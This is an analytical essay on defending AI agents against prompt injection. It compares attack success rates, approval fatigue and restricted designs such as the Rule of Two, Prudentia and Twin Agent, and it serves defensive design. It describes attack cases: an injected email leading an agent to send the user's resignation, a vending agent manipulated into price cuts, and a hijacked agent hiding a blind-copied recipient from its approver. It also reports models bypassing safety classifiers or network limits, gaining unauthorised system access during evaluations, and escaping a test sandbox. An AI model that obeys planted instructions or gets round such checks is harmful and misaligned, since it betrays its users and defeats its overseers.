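AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model that its developers had trained to resist injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like routine company procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate messages. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues also compared automated search with human competitors on a subset of scenarios. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans, taken together, succeeded every time.

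These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary deployer in some ways. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when attacking the filters, they could see a confidence score that would be hidden from a stranger emailing a company. At least two of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so their results are weak evidence about attacks that use a planted invoice. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a useful but limited layer of defence.

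The models were also older than today's. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, but success rates ranged only from 0.5% to 8.5%. Defences added to a model fared worse. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model and found that leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

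Two later experiments suggest that a very low success rate may reflect a weak attacker more than a secure model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) first ran the best earlier automated attacks against two versions of GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. Then they trained the same small attacking model more effectively. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against one version and 45.0% against the other. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against a GPT-6 model it had never trained on. An attacker who gets no feedback from a company's inbox may therefore still succeed by practising on another model first.

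*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested models in 100 scenarios against teams of attacking agents. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 tries. Against attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320 tries. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only about 1%. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, so a model could count as hijacked even if it would have refused to do something harmful.

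Beating the best models' defences now takes either a specially trained attacker or many automated tries by a strong one, and that gives defenders something to detect. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine their attempts. But attackers get access to better models too, so a deployer shouldn't assume that this year's test result will hold next year.

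### Irreversible losses

A company can't reverse every bad action, so even an occasional successful attack may be more than it can tolerate. It can't make a leaked medical record secret again, and the money from a fraudulent transfer may be gone before anyone notices. David C concludes that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The record of actual losses provides weaker support. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. He also predicted that coding agents would have a disaster in 2026 on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Supporters of restriction therefore rely mostly on the kind of harm that is possible, not on how often it has happened.

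This premise also applies to fewer actions than the conclusion does, because some actions are easy to undo. If an agent moves a meeting, for example, anyone can move it back. Even a deployer who accepts the whole argument still has to decide which losses are bad enough to justify giving up useful work, and that requires estimating how likely and how large those losses are.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a test that developers can apply. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties in one session:

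- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Some requests are an exception because they need all three properties without a new session (a fresh context window). The agent must not handle these requests autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

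Property C is broader than its counterpart in the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files or pays an invoice has property C even if no information leaves the company.

Meta's first example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders (A), searches the user's inbox (B) and sends replies (C). A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the agent read email only from trusted senders, though a trusted sender's account can be hacked. The developer could remove B by running the agent without real data, which works for testing but not for managing a real inbox. Or the developer could restrict C by letting the agent send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks each draft. Restricting C keeps most of what the user wanted,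 but the assistant can no longer answer strangers on its own.

An internal coding agent works on a company's production systems (B) and changes them (C). Its developers want it to operate at scale with few human interruptions, so Meta's solution is to remove untrusted input (A). Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter blocks to catch mistakes. The agent then can't consult public documentation or act on a customer's bug report. Text that an employee pastes in from outside can also slip past the filter.

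An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. It might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to those systems. Starting a new session also helps, but only if the agent carries no text over from the old one. If it saves notes from a web page and reads them the next day, those notes are still untrusted input.

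### Objections to the rule

**The rule permits a harmful combination.** Willison liked the rule but soon noticed that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. That pair can do damage without access to private data. For instance, an agent that reads public comments and can post from a company's official account could publish an attacker's message.

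Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without B may make changes only where they don't affect the user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". This reply fixes the rule, but only by defining B broadly. B now includes the official account and anything else an attacker could damage, so a developer who reads it as "private data" will apply the rule incorrectly.

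The rule that inspired Meta's is stricter in this respect. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a 2019 guideline for the code behind Google's Chrome browser, which allows at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser developers can switch to a safer language, but agent developers have no equivalent choice because the model itself can't handle hostile input safely. By analogy, an agent could have untrusted input or high privilege but not both, which is close to David C's rule about dropping privileges.

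**Supervision may not work.** Willison reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid developers approved or refused a coding agent's requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters swapped in a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89%. Anthropic was promoting that reviewer, but the human result is still poor enough to cast doubt on the exception for supervised agents as many companies would apply it. Using the automatic reviewer as the supervisor would catch more dangerous commands, but the agent would again have all three properties and depend on a probabilistic defence. Human approval is more credible when requests are rare and specific, such as when a clerk phones suppliers to confirm two changes of bank details a week.

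**The rule restricts some of the most useful products.** The finance assistant from the first section needs all three properties, since it reads strangers' invoices, uses company records and makes payments. The rule therefore requires a person to approve its payments. That is a small burden for a company with ten invoices a day, but a large one for a company that bought the assistant to eliminate approvals. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses won't fit the rule easily, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. In his commentary on the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison admits that giving up arbitrary tasks is "not a popular trade-off".

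Supporters reply that deployers can often choose a restriction that removes little capability. Willison thinks the easiest one is to block the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for ChatGPT by limiting outbound network requests. But OpenAI made it optional, and Stuckey described it as a tool for people with an elevated risk profile, for whom the protection is worth the lost functions.

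In a 2025 talk, Willison described the enormous value he was getting from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, and how much the risks worried him. Even after every attack failed in the July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, he decided to put more effort into finding a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

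## The case for the strongest model with layered defences

The large AI laboratories sell agents that read untrusted text, access private data and take actions, a combination that Meta's rule forbids without supervision. People who defend these products think a deployer should use the most capable model available and reduce the risk with training, filters, monitoring and requests for confirmation.

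Supporters of using the strongest model with layered defences argue that newer models resist text planted by attackers far better than older ones, and that most of the work people give agents has modest stakes. They also argue that restrictions block legitimate work, which may drive staff to less safe tools, and that a capable model makes fewer harmful mistakes when nobody is attacking it. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the others have less support.

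### The laboratories' position

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states this view clearly. It discusses an agent that clicks and types in the user's own web browser. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that deterministic guarantees are hard to give. It aims to find attacks before outsiders do and make them steadily harder to carry out.

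OpenAI trained a model to attack its own agent. The attacking model writes text to plant where the agent will read it, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text. In one attack it found, an email contained instructions to send the user's resignation to the CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks that work, and uses the records to improve the safeguards around it. The agent also asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

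OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. That restricts the agent's permissions, so even this side of the debate doesn't rely entirely on the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two layers outside the model. Probes inspect the results of tool calls and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers, because one screens the model's inputs and the other its actions. But both are trained to recognise what looks suspicious, so an instruction that resembles routine office procedure might get past both.

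PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports similar layering at Google and Microsoft. Google has announced autonomous systems that detect and respond to threats in real time. Microsoft combines hardened prompts and filters with its information-flow system, FIDES, so a deployer can include a structural guarantee among the layers. The article also describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as still a meaningful risk.

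### How much better newer models resist

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 has unusually detailed figures. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each scenario. The browser tests used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, with ten attempts per scenario. The figures below are for models that reason at length before acting. The safeguards are probes in the coding and computer-use tests and auto mode in the browser tests.

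| Model | Setting | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
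| Mythos 5 | Browser | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, so this improvement took about two months. Attacks on an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 50.7% of browser attempts without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 card. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that that model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card.

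The first section's figure of zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in the browser was measured with safeguards in place. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Mythos 5 provides the best evidence for layering, since attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios against the model alone and in none with auto mode. But the benefit depends on the setting, and probes hardly helped Opus 4.8 with computer use.

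OpenAI reports a similar trend in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a more powerful attacking model that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message, succeeded against Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and checked that the model wasn't just refusing more requests. Both findings matter because a model that does less is harder to attack but no more useful to a deployer.

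Direct injections aren't the finance assistant's main problem, though. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a newer model. The model scored 99.99% against direct injections but 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in material the agent reads. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 still worked.

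Comparing one laboratory's score with another's is not a sound way to rank models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of its own indirect-injection tests. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against the same model 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen. The figures for its own Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and it tested rivals through their public services, with whatever safeguards those had. The benchmark also reuses 1,130 attacks that people wrote against earlier models, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do by working on Opus 5 directly.

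The best evidence on Google's models is the Google DeepMind study from the previous section, in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker attackers but not always a copy of itself. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from such results.

### Capability and robustness are different things

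The case for the strongest model depends on capability and resistance to attacks improving together. They often do across generations, because laboratories put more effort into training each new model to resist. But within a generation, the more capable model can be less resistant. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against the weaker Sonnet 5. With computer use, attacks succeeded less often against Mythos 5 (0.82% of attempts) than against Sonnet 5 (2.25%). A deployer who wants resistance should therefore compare the models' results for its own kind of agent.

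The deployer also doesn't always get the model it chose, and wouldn't know this from the model's name alone. Anthropic explains in its system card for Fable 5.1 that when certain classifiers block a request, its products can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 reflect this fallback.

Some academic researchers with no model to sell also favour training. Li and colleagues compared ten defences on AgentDyn, their benchmark of tasks that force an agent to change its plan. They judged that training a model to resist injection could be "a more pragmatic and effective defensive strategy", because Meta SecAlign, the model trained this way, kept most of its usefulness while rigid designs lost much of theirs. Attacks still succeeded against Meta SecAlign about 9% of the time.

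These results show that the training made the agent practical to deploy, but they are weaker evidence that it made the agent secure. Li and colleagues used a standard attack template and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. Narisetty and colleagues note that Meta SecAlign fell to 96% of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, so the training didn't make it safe from attackers who studied it.

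### One attempt or a determined attacker

Laboratories usually publish attack success rates per attempt, but a deployer often needs to know the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. For Claude Opus 4.5, the older model from the first section, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model still resisted attacks better than models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose rates went as high as 92%.

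The climb is slower than the first section's simple formula predicts, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let q_s be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario s. The rate per attempt is the average of q_s over all the scenarios. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the chance that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once is the average of

1 − (1 − q_s)^k

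Two models can therefore have the same attack success rate per attempt but very different rates per attacker. Opus 5's 3.70% rate in the browser represents about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 40 of them would have had at least one success. Only 11 did, and about 43% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded.

A company whose setup resembles one of the 118 resistant scenarios may face very little risk from these attacks, but if its setup resembles one of the other 11, the second or third attempt will probably succeed. The published average doesn't reflect the risk in either case, and a company can't tell which group it is in without attacking its own agent.

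A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on the setting, so test results from one setting may not show a buyer how vulnerable the model is in another. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

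The relevant rate depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends one invoice to each of ten thousand companies makes only one attempt per company, so each company can use the rate for a single attempt. Someone who wants the patient records of a particular hospital will keep trying. For that hospital, Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts is more relevant than its 0.2% after one, and even 2.0% is too low if the attacker is more patient or more skilled than the one in the test.

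Anthropic replies that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers don't know the details of the deployment and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point when the attacker is a stranger emailing a company. But the Shade attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5, so in that respect the test was too easy.

Detection is also harder when attackers practise elsewhere first. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulation of the agent behind it. GPT-Red refined its attacks in the simulation, then used them on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Monitoring the live agent would not have detected any of this practice. Ordinary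 criminals don't have GPT-Red, which took an enormous amount of computing power to train, but they could use a weaker model in the same way.

OpenAI's tests also confirm that a low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker. Human red-teamers found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red found them in 84% of the same scenarios, and a deployer can't choose which kind of attacker it faces.

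### Modest stakes and blocked work

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how one laboratory matches restrictions to the stakes. Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off or limits agent mode, live connections to other services, file downloads and several other features. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives at prominent organisations, and writes that it is "not necessary for most users". Elsewhere, OpenAI labels risky network features and lets users decide whether to use them.

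Most people plausibly don't need this much protection. Someone who asks for a summary of public news articles, in an account with no private data, has little to lose. But an attack during a low-stakes task can do serious harm. The request for an out-of-office reply was trivial, and the agent still resigned from the user's job. A deployer should judge the stakes by the agent's permissions, whatever its typical task, because an attacker will choose the most valuable action the agent can take.

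Lockdown Mode lacks features that some employees need. For example, an employee who needs current prices from a supplier's website can't get them from a stored copy. That employee might paste the company's documents into a personal account with another service, where the company has no filters, logs or control over permissions. If many people did this, the restriction would make the company less safe overall.

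This is a guess about how staff behave, and OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode includes no figures on it. A deployer can test the guess, for instance by comparing traffic to outside AI services before and after restricting an agent. The deployer can also choose restrictions that are less likely to cause the problem. Lockdown Mode, for example, lets administrators decide which apps, and which actions within them, stay available. The argument is therefore stronger against blanket restrictions than against restriction in general.

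### Mistakes without an attacker

Most of the restricted designs do little about an agent's own errors, so a better model has an advantage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits users set. For a company that rarely faces attacks, this could prevent more damage than any defence against injection.

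But greater capability doesn't reduce every kind of error. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often, and sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. A clerk might not check a confident wrong answer about whether an invoice had been paid. During internal use, Opus 5 also occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task, though in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

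A more capable agent can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models, during tests of hacking skill, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A finance assistant isn't doing hacking exercises, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave, but they do show that a model with a good record still needs limits on what it can reach.

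### Whether a falling rate can replace a bound

Narisetty and colleagues rightly object that a defence whose chance of failure rises with repeated attempts reduces incidents without bounding them, but many businesses accept unbounded risks. Shops accept some theft and card companies accept some fraud because the losses are small compared with revenue and rarely arrive all at once. A deployer can treat prompt injection the same way if its losses meet those conditions.

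Independence is the hardest of these to get. Anthropic notes that a single piece of text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Suppose a company gives a thousand employees the same assistant and an attacker emails all of them. If vulnerability clusters as it did in the browser tests, a 0.2% success rate is more likely to mean that no assistants fail, or that hundreds do, than that about two fail. The company therefore can't count on its losses being small and steady, which is what makes shoplifting tolerable.

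A company can sometimes limit the loss from an attack without weakening the model. If the payment system caps the assistant's total payments to new payees at $500 a day, the attack success rate affects only how often the company loses up to $500. That cap is a structural guarantee, and it doesn't restrict the assistant on days when the company pays only suppliers it knows. Lowering the attack success rate is then worth a lot, because each reduction saves money and the company can afford the loss on the worst day.

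No such cap exists for a hospital's patient records, because the first serious leak may expose all of them. Suppose ten determined attackers a year each have an independent 2% chance of success. The hospital then has about an 18% chance of a breach each year. A model that cut each attacker's chance to 0.2% would bring this down to about 2%. But the hospital would be relying on a forecast of how many attackers will come and how good they will be, and a newer attacking model could make that forecast wrong even if the hospital's own system didn't change.

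OpenAI itself disables some features entirely for its most exposed customers where it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", rather than ask them to rely on such a forecast.

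## The case that better design removes most of the cost

The first two views differ on whether guarantees are worth a large loss of capability. A third view, most common among researchers who build restricted agents, is that the loss is much smaller than it looks. These researchers argue that published tests compare restricted and unrestricted agents unfairly, and that early designs blocked far more information than security required.

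The complaint about testing is right for deployers who would otherwise have a person approve the agent's actions. The claim about design is only partly right, because some newer designs regain the ability to do lost tasks by giving up the security guarantee.

### An unequal comparison

Kolluri and colleagues start from how people use agents. In one popular code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read files on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. On benchmarks, however, researchers let an unrestricted agent take every action, as if somebody had approved it. They test restricted agents with nobody available to approve anything, so an agent fails any task that requires breaking a policy. In this comparison, restrictions reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

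Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that put both kinds of agent on the same footing. For each task i, let v(i) be the number of tool calls that need a person's approval. Then, for n tasks:

approval load = the sum of v(i) over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(i) ≤ k) / n

TCR@k is the task completion rate when a person will approve at most k actions per task. TCR@0 is the rate when the agent works on its own, and TCR@∞ is the rate with unlimited approvals.

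Suppose the finance assistant completes four of its five tasks. If a clerk must approve every consequential action, summarising the overnight email takes no approvals, forwarding a report to a named colleague takes one, paying a supplier an amount the clerk typed takes one, and paying two invoices that arrived by email takes two. The approval load is 4, TCR@0 is 20% and TCR@∞ is 80%.

If the system also labels which data is trusted and asks the clerk only when a call breaks a policy, the report and the typed payment go through without approval, because no untrusted text influenced them. The approval load falls to 2 and TCR@0 rises to 60%. When neither agent has any help, the restricted agent is ahead by 40 points. The usual comparison uses 80% for the unrestricted agent, which makes security appear to reduce performance by 20 points.

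The right comparison depends on what the company would do otherwise. If the clerk was going to approve every payment anyway, the labels save work and have no downside. But a company that trusts the model to resist attacks can run the unrestricted agent without approvals and get the full 80%, so it would lose 20 points by adding the restriction.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that deployers require approvals, a practice that is becoming less common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of its coding agent on most individual and team plans now use a classifier instead of asking the user about each action.

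### Fewer approvals for the same work

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first is a plain agent that needs approval for every consequential action. The second adds labels, so it needs approval only when a call breaks a policy. The third, FIDES, also hides untrusted data in variables. The fourth, Prudentia, is their own design and builds on FIDES.

| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
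|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Plain | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Labels only | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Plain | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Labels only | 42.5% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Plain | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
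| GPT-5 | Labels only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, labels alone cut the number of approvals by a third and left the completion rate unchanged. The GPT-5 results are the best evidence for this view. Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without human help, about as many as the plain agent completed with unlimited approvals. When Prudentia could ask for help, it needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the plain agent needed about three for every four.

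Prudentia gets these results by giving the planner the rules. In FIDES, the planner isn't given the policies, so it may open an untrusted email it didn't need to read and then be unable to make a payment. Prudentia's planner is given the policy for each tool and the current label on its own context. Before it opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

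It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls, and the agent then completes the tasks without further approval.

These gains depend on a capable planner. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks unaided, against 50.3% for FIDES. Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to security, since the plain agent didn't get Prudentia's planning step or worked examples. Prudentia also uses many more tokens, and with GPT-4o it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as labels alone, though that was still only about four to six cents. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this cost.

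Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals. Its completion rate was higher than the plain agent's in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and equal in the other. It did better because the planted instructions, which its planner never saw, often confused the plain agent.

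WASP is close to an ideal case for this design, though. Its only legitimate tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything a stranger wrote.

### Whether approvals should count as security

TCR@k counts every approved action as safe. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would stop any malicious call that needed approval. The evidence on how people behave makes that assumption hard to believe.

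Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That isn't damning by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's earlier experiment with paid testers is more worrying, because they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they may have been less careful than usual.

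*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so warning staff about the risk may not help much.

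Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less carefully.

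Kolluri and colleagues also discuss fatigue, and see it as a reason to use labels. They are partly right, since an agent that asks seven times instead of fifty should keep people more alert. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts reduce the risk without guaranteeing that a person will catch every dangerous command.

Endorsement also makes each mistake more harmful. Wrongly approving one payment loses the company that payment, but if the clerk endorses an email with a hidden instruction, the instruction becomes trusted and the agent can act on it any number of times. So a design can reduce its approval load by making each approval more dangerous, and TCR@k doesn't measure this.

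An attentive person can also approve the wrong thing. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A hijacked agent blind-copies the attacker and leaves this out when describing the email to the approver. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a hijacked agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. Trusted software should therefore write the description from the tool call itself. The tests used simulated people and language models, so they don't show how often real users would notice the extra recipient.

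Having a model approve an agent's actions instead of a person makes approval less tiring, but the check is still probabilistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

A cautious deployer should therefore treat the guarantee as covering only the tasks an agent completes without human approval. For Prudentia with GPT-5, that is 72.7% of tasks rather than 80.0%. The deployer also has to configure the agent to block calls that break a policy instead of asking for approval, because a tired clerk could approve an attack.

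### Letting more information through

If approvals are weak, agents have to complete more tasks without them. This is hardest when the right action depends on what the agent reads. Three recent designs pass some of that information to the model that acts, with progressively looser limits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows short hints in ordinary language. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) allows whatever a small trained model selects as necessary for the task.

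The table shows how each did against standard attacks, which the attackers hadn't adapted to the design.

| Design | Test | Completion, undefended | Completion, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed separation | Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Type-directed separation | Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
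| Type-directed separation | Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| ATrust | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 63.3% | 37.8% | 4.4% |

**Type-directed separation keeps the guarantee.** In the shopping test, a quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. A malicious reviewer can give a false score but can't tell the agent to do anything, because a number can't contain an instruction. The scheduling agent similarly receives a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of slots.

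The guarantee covers only the text the designer treats as untrusted. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly. On a real marketplace the seller may write that page, so the designer would also have to restrict the product description.

Fixing bugs is harder, because the useful information in a bug report is mostly prose. The quarantined model reduces the report to a category of bug, an estimate of how complex the fix is, and a list of file and line numbers. A second model, which never sees the report, uses these to write three plans. A third model reads the report and returns only the number of the best plan. An attacker can influence which lines the agent looks at and which plan it chooses, but can't write the plan.

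This agent completed about a third fewer tasks than the undefended one. Its designers also needed considerable testing to decide what the quarantined model should pass on, and a deployer with unusual tasks would have to repeat that work. So good design removed the performance loss in the two tests where a few numbers or choices contained nearly everything the agent needed, but left much of it in the third.

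Twin Agent relaxes the guarantee. It uses one agent that reads everything but can't take consequential actions, and another that acts but never reads untrusted text directly. At each step, the reading agent reviews the acting agent's actions so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. Hints can be this short because the agents already share most of the context, so a hint only has to supply what is missing for the next action. A detector screens each hint, and the acting agent gets a warning not to treat hints as commands.

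Twin Agent matched the undefended agent at fixing bugs, while an agent with no communication across the boundary fixed none. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks with the same model. Hu and colleagues had reduced CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computation, but they put its completion rate with ten retries at only about 35%. Twin Agent did have a large loss on AgentDojo's Slack tasks that is not visible in its average. Completion there fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while it rose in the other three settings.

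But the security depends on the empirical claims that short injections rarely work on the best models and that the detector catches most of those that would. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used a model to search for persuasive hints, then planted text telling the reading agent to copy one. The reading agent copied the hint every time. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so the original successes look random, but an attacker can also try repeatedly.

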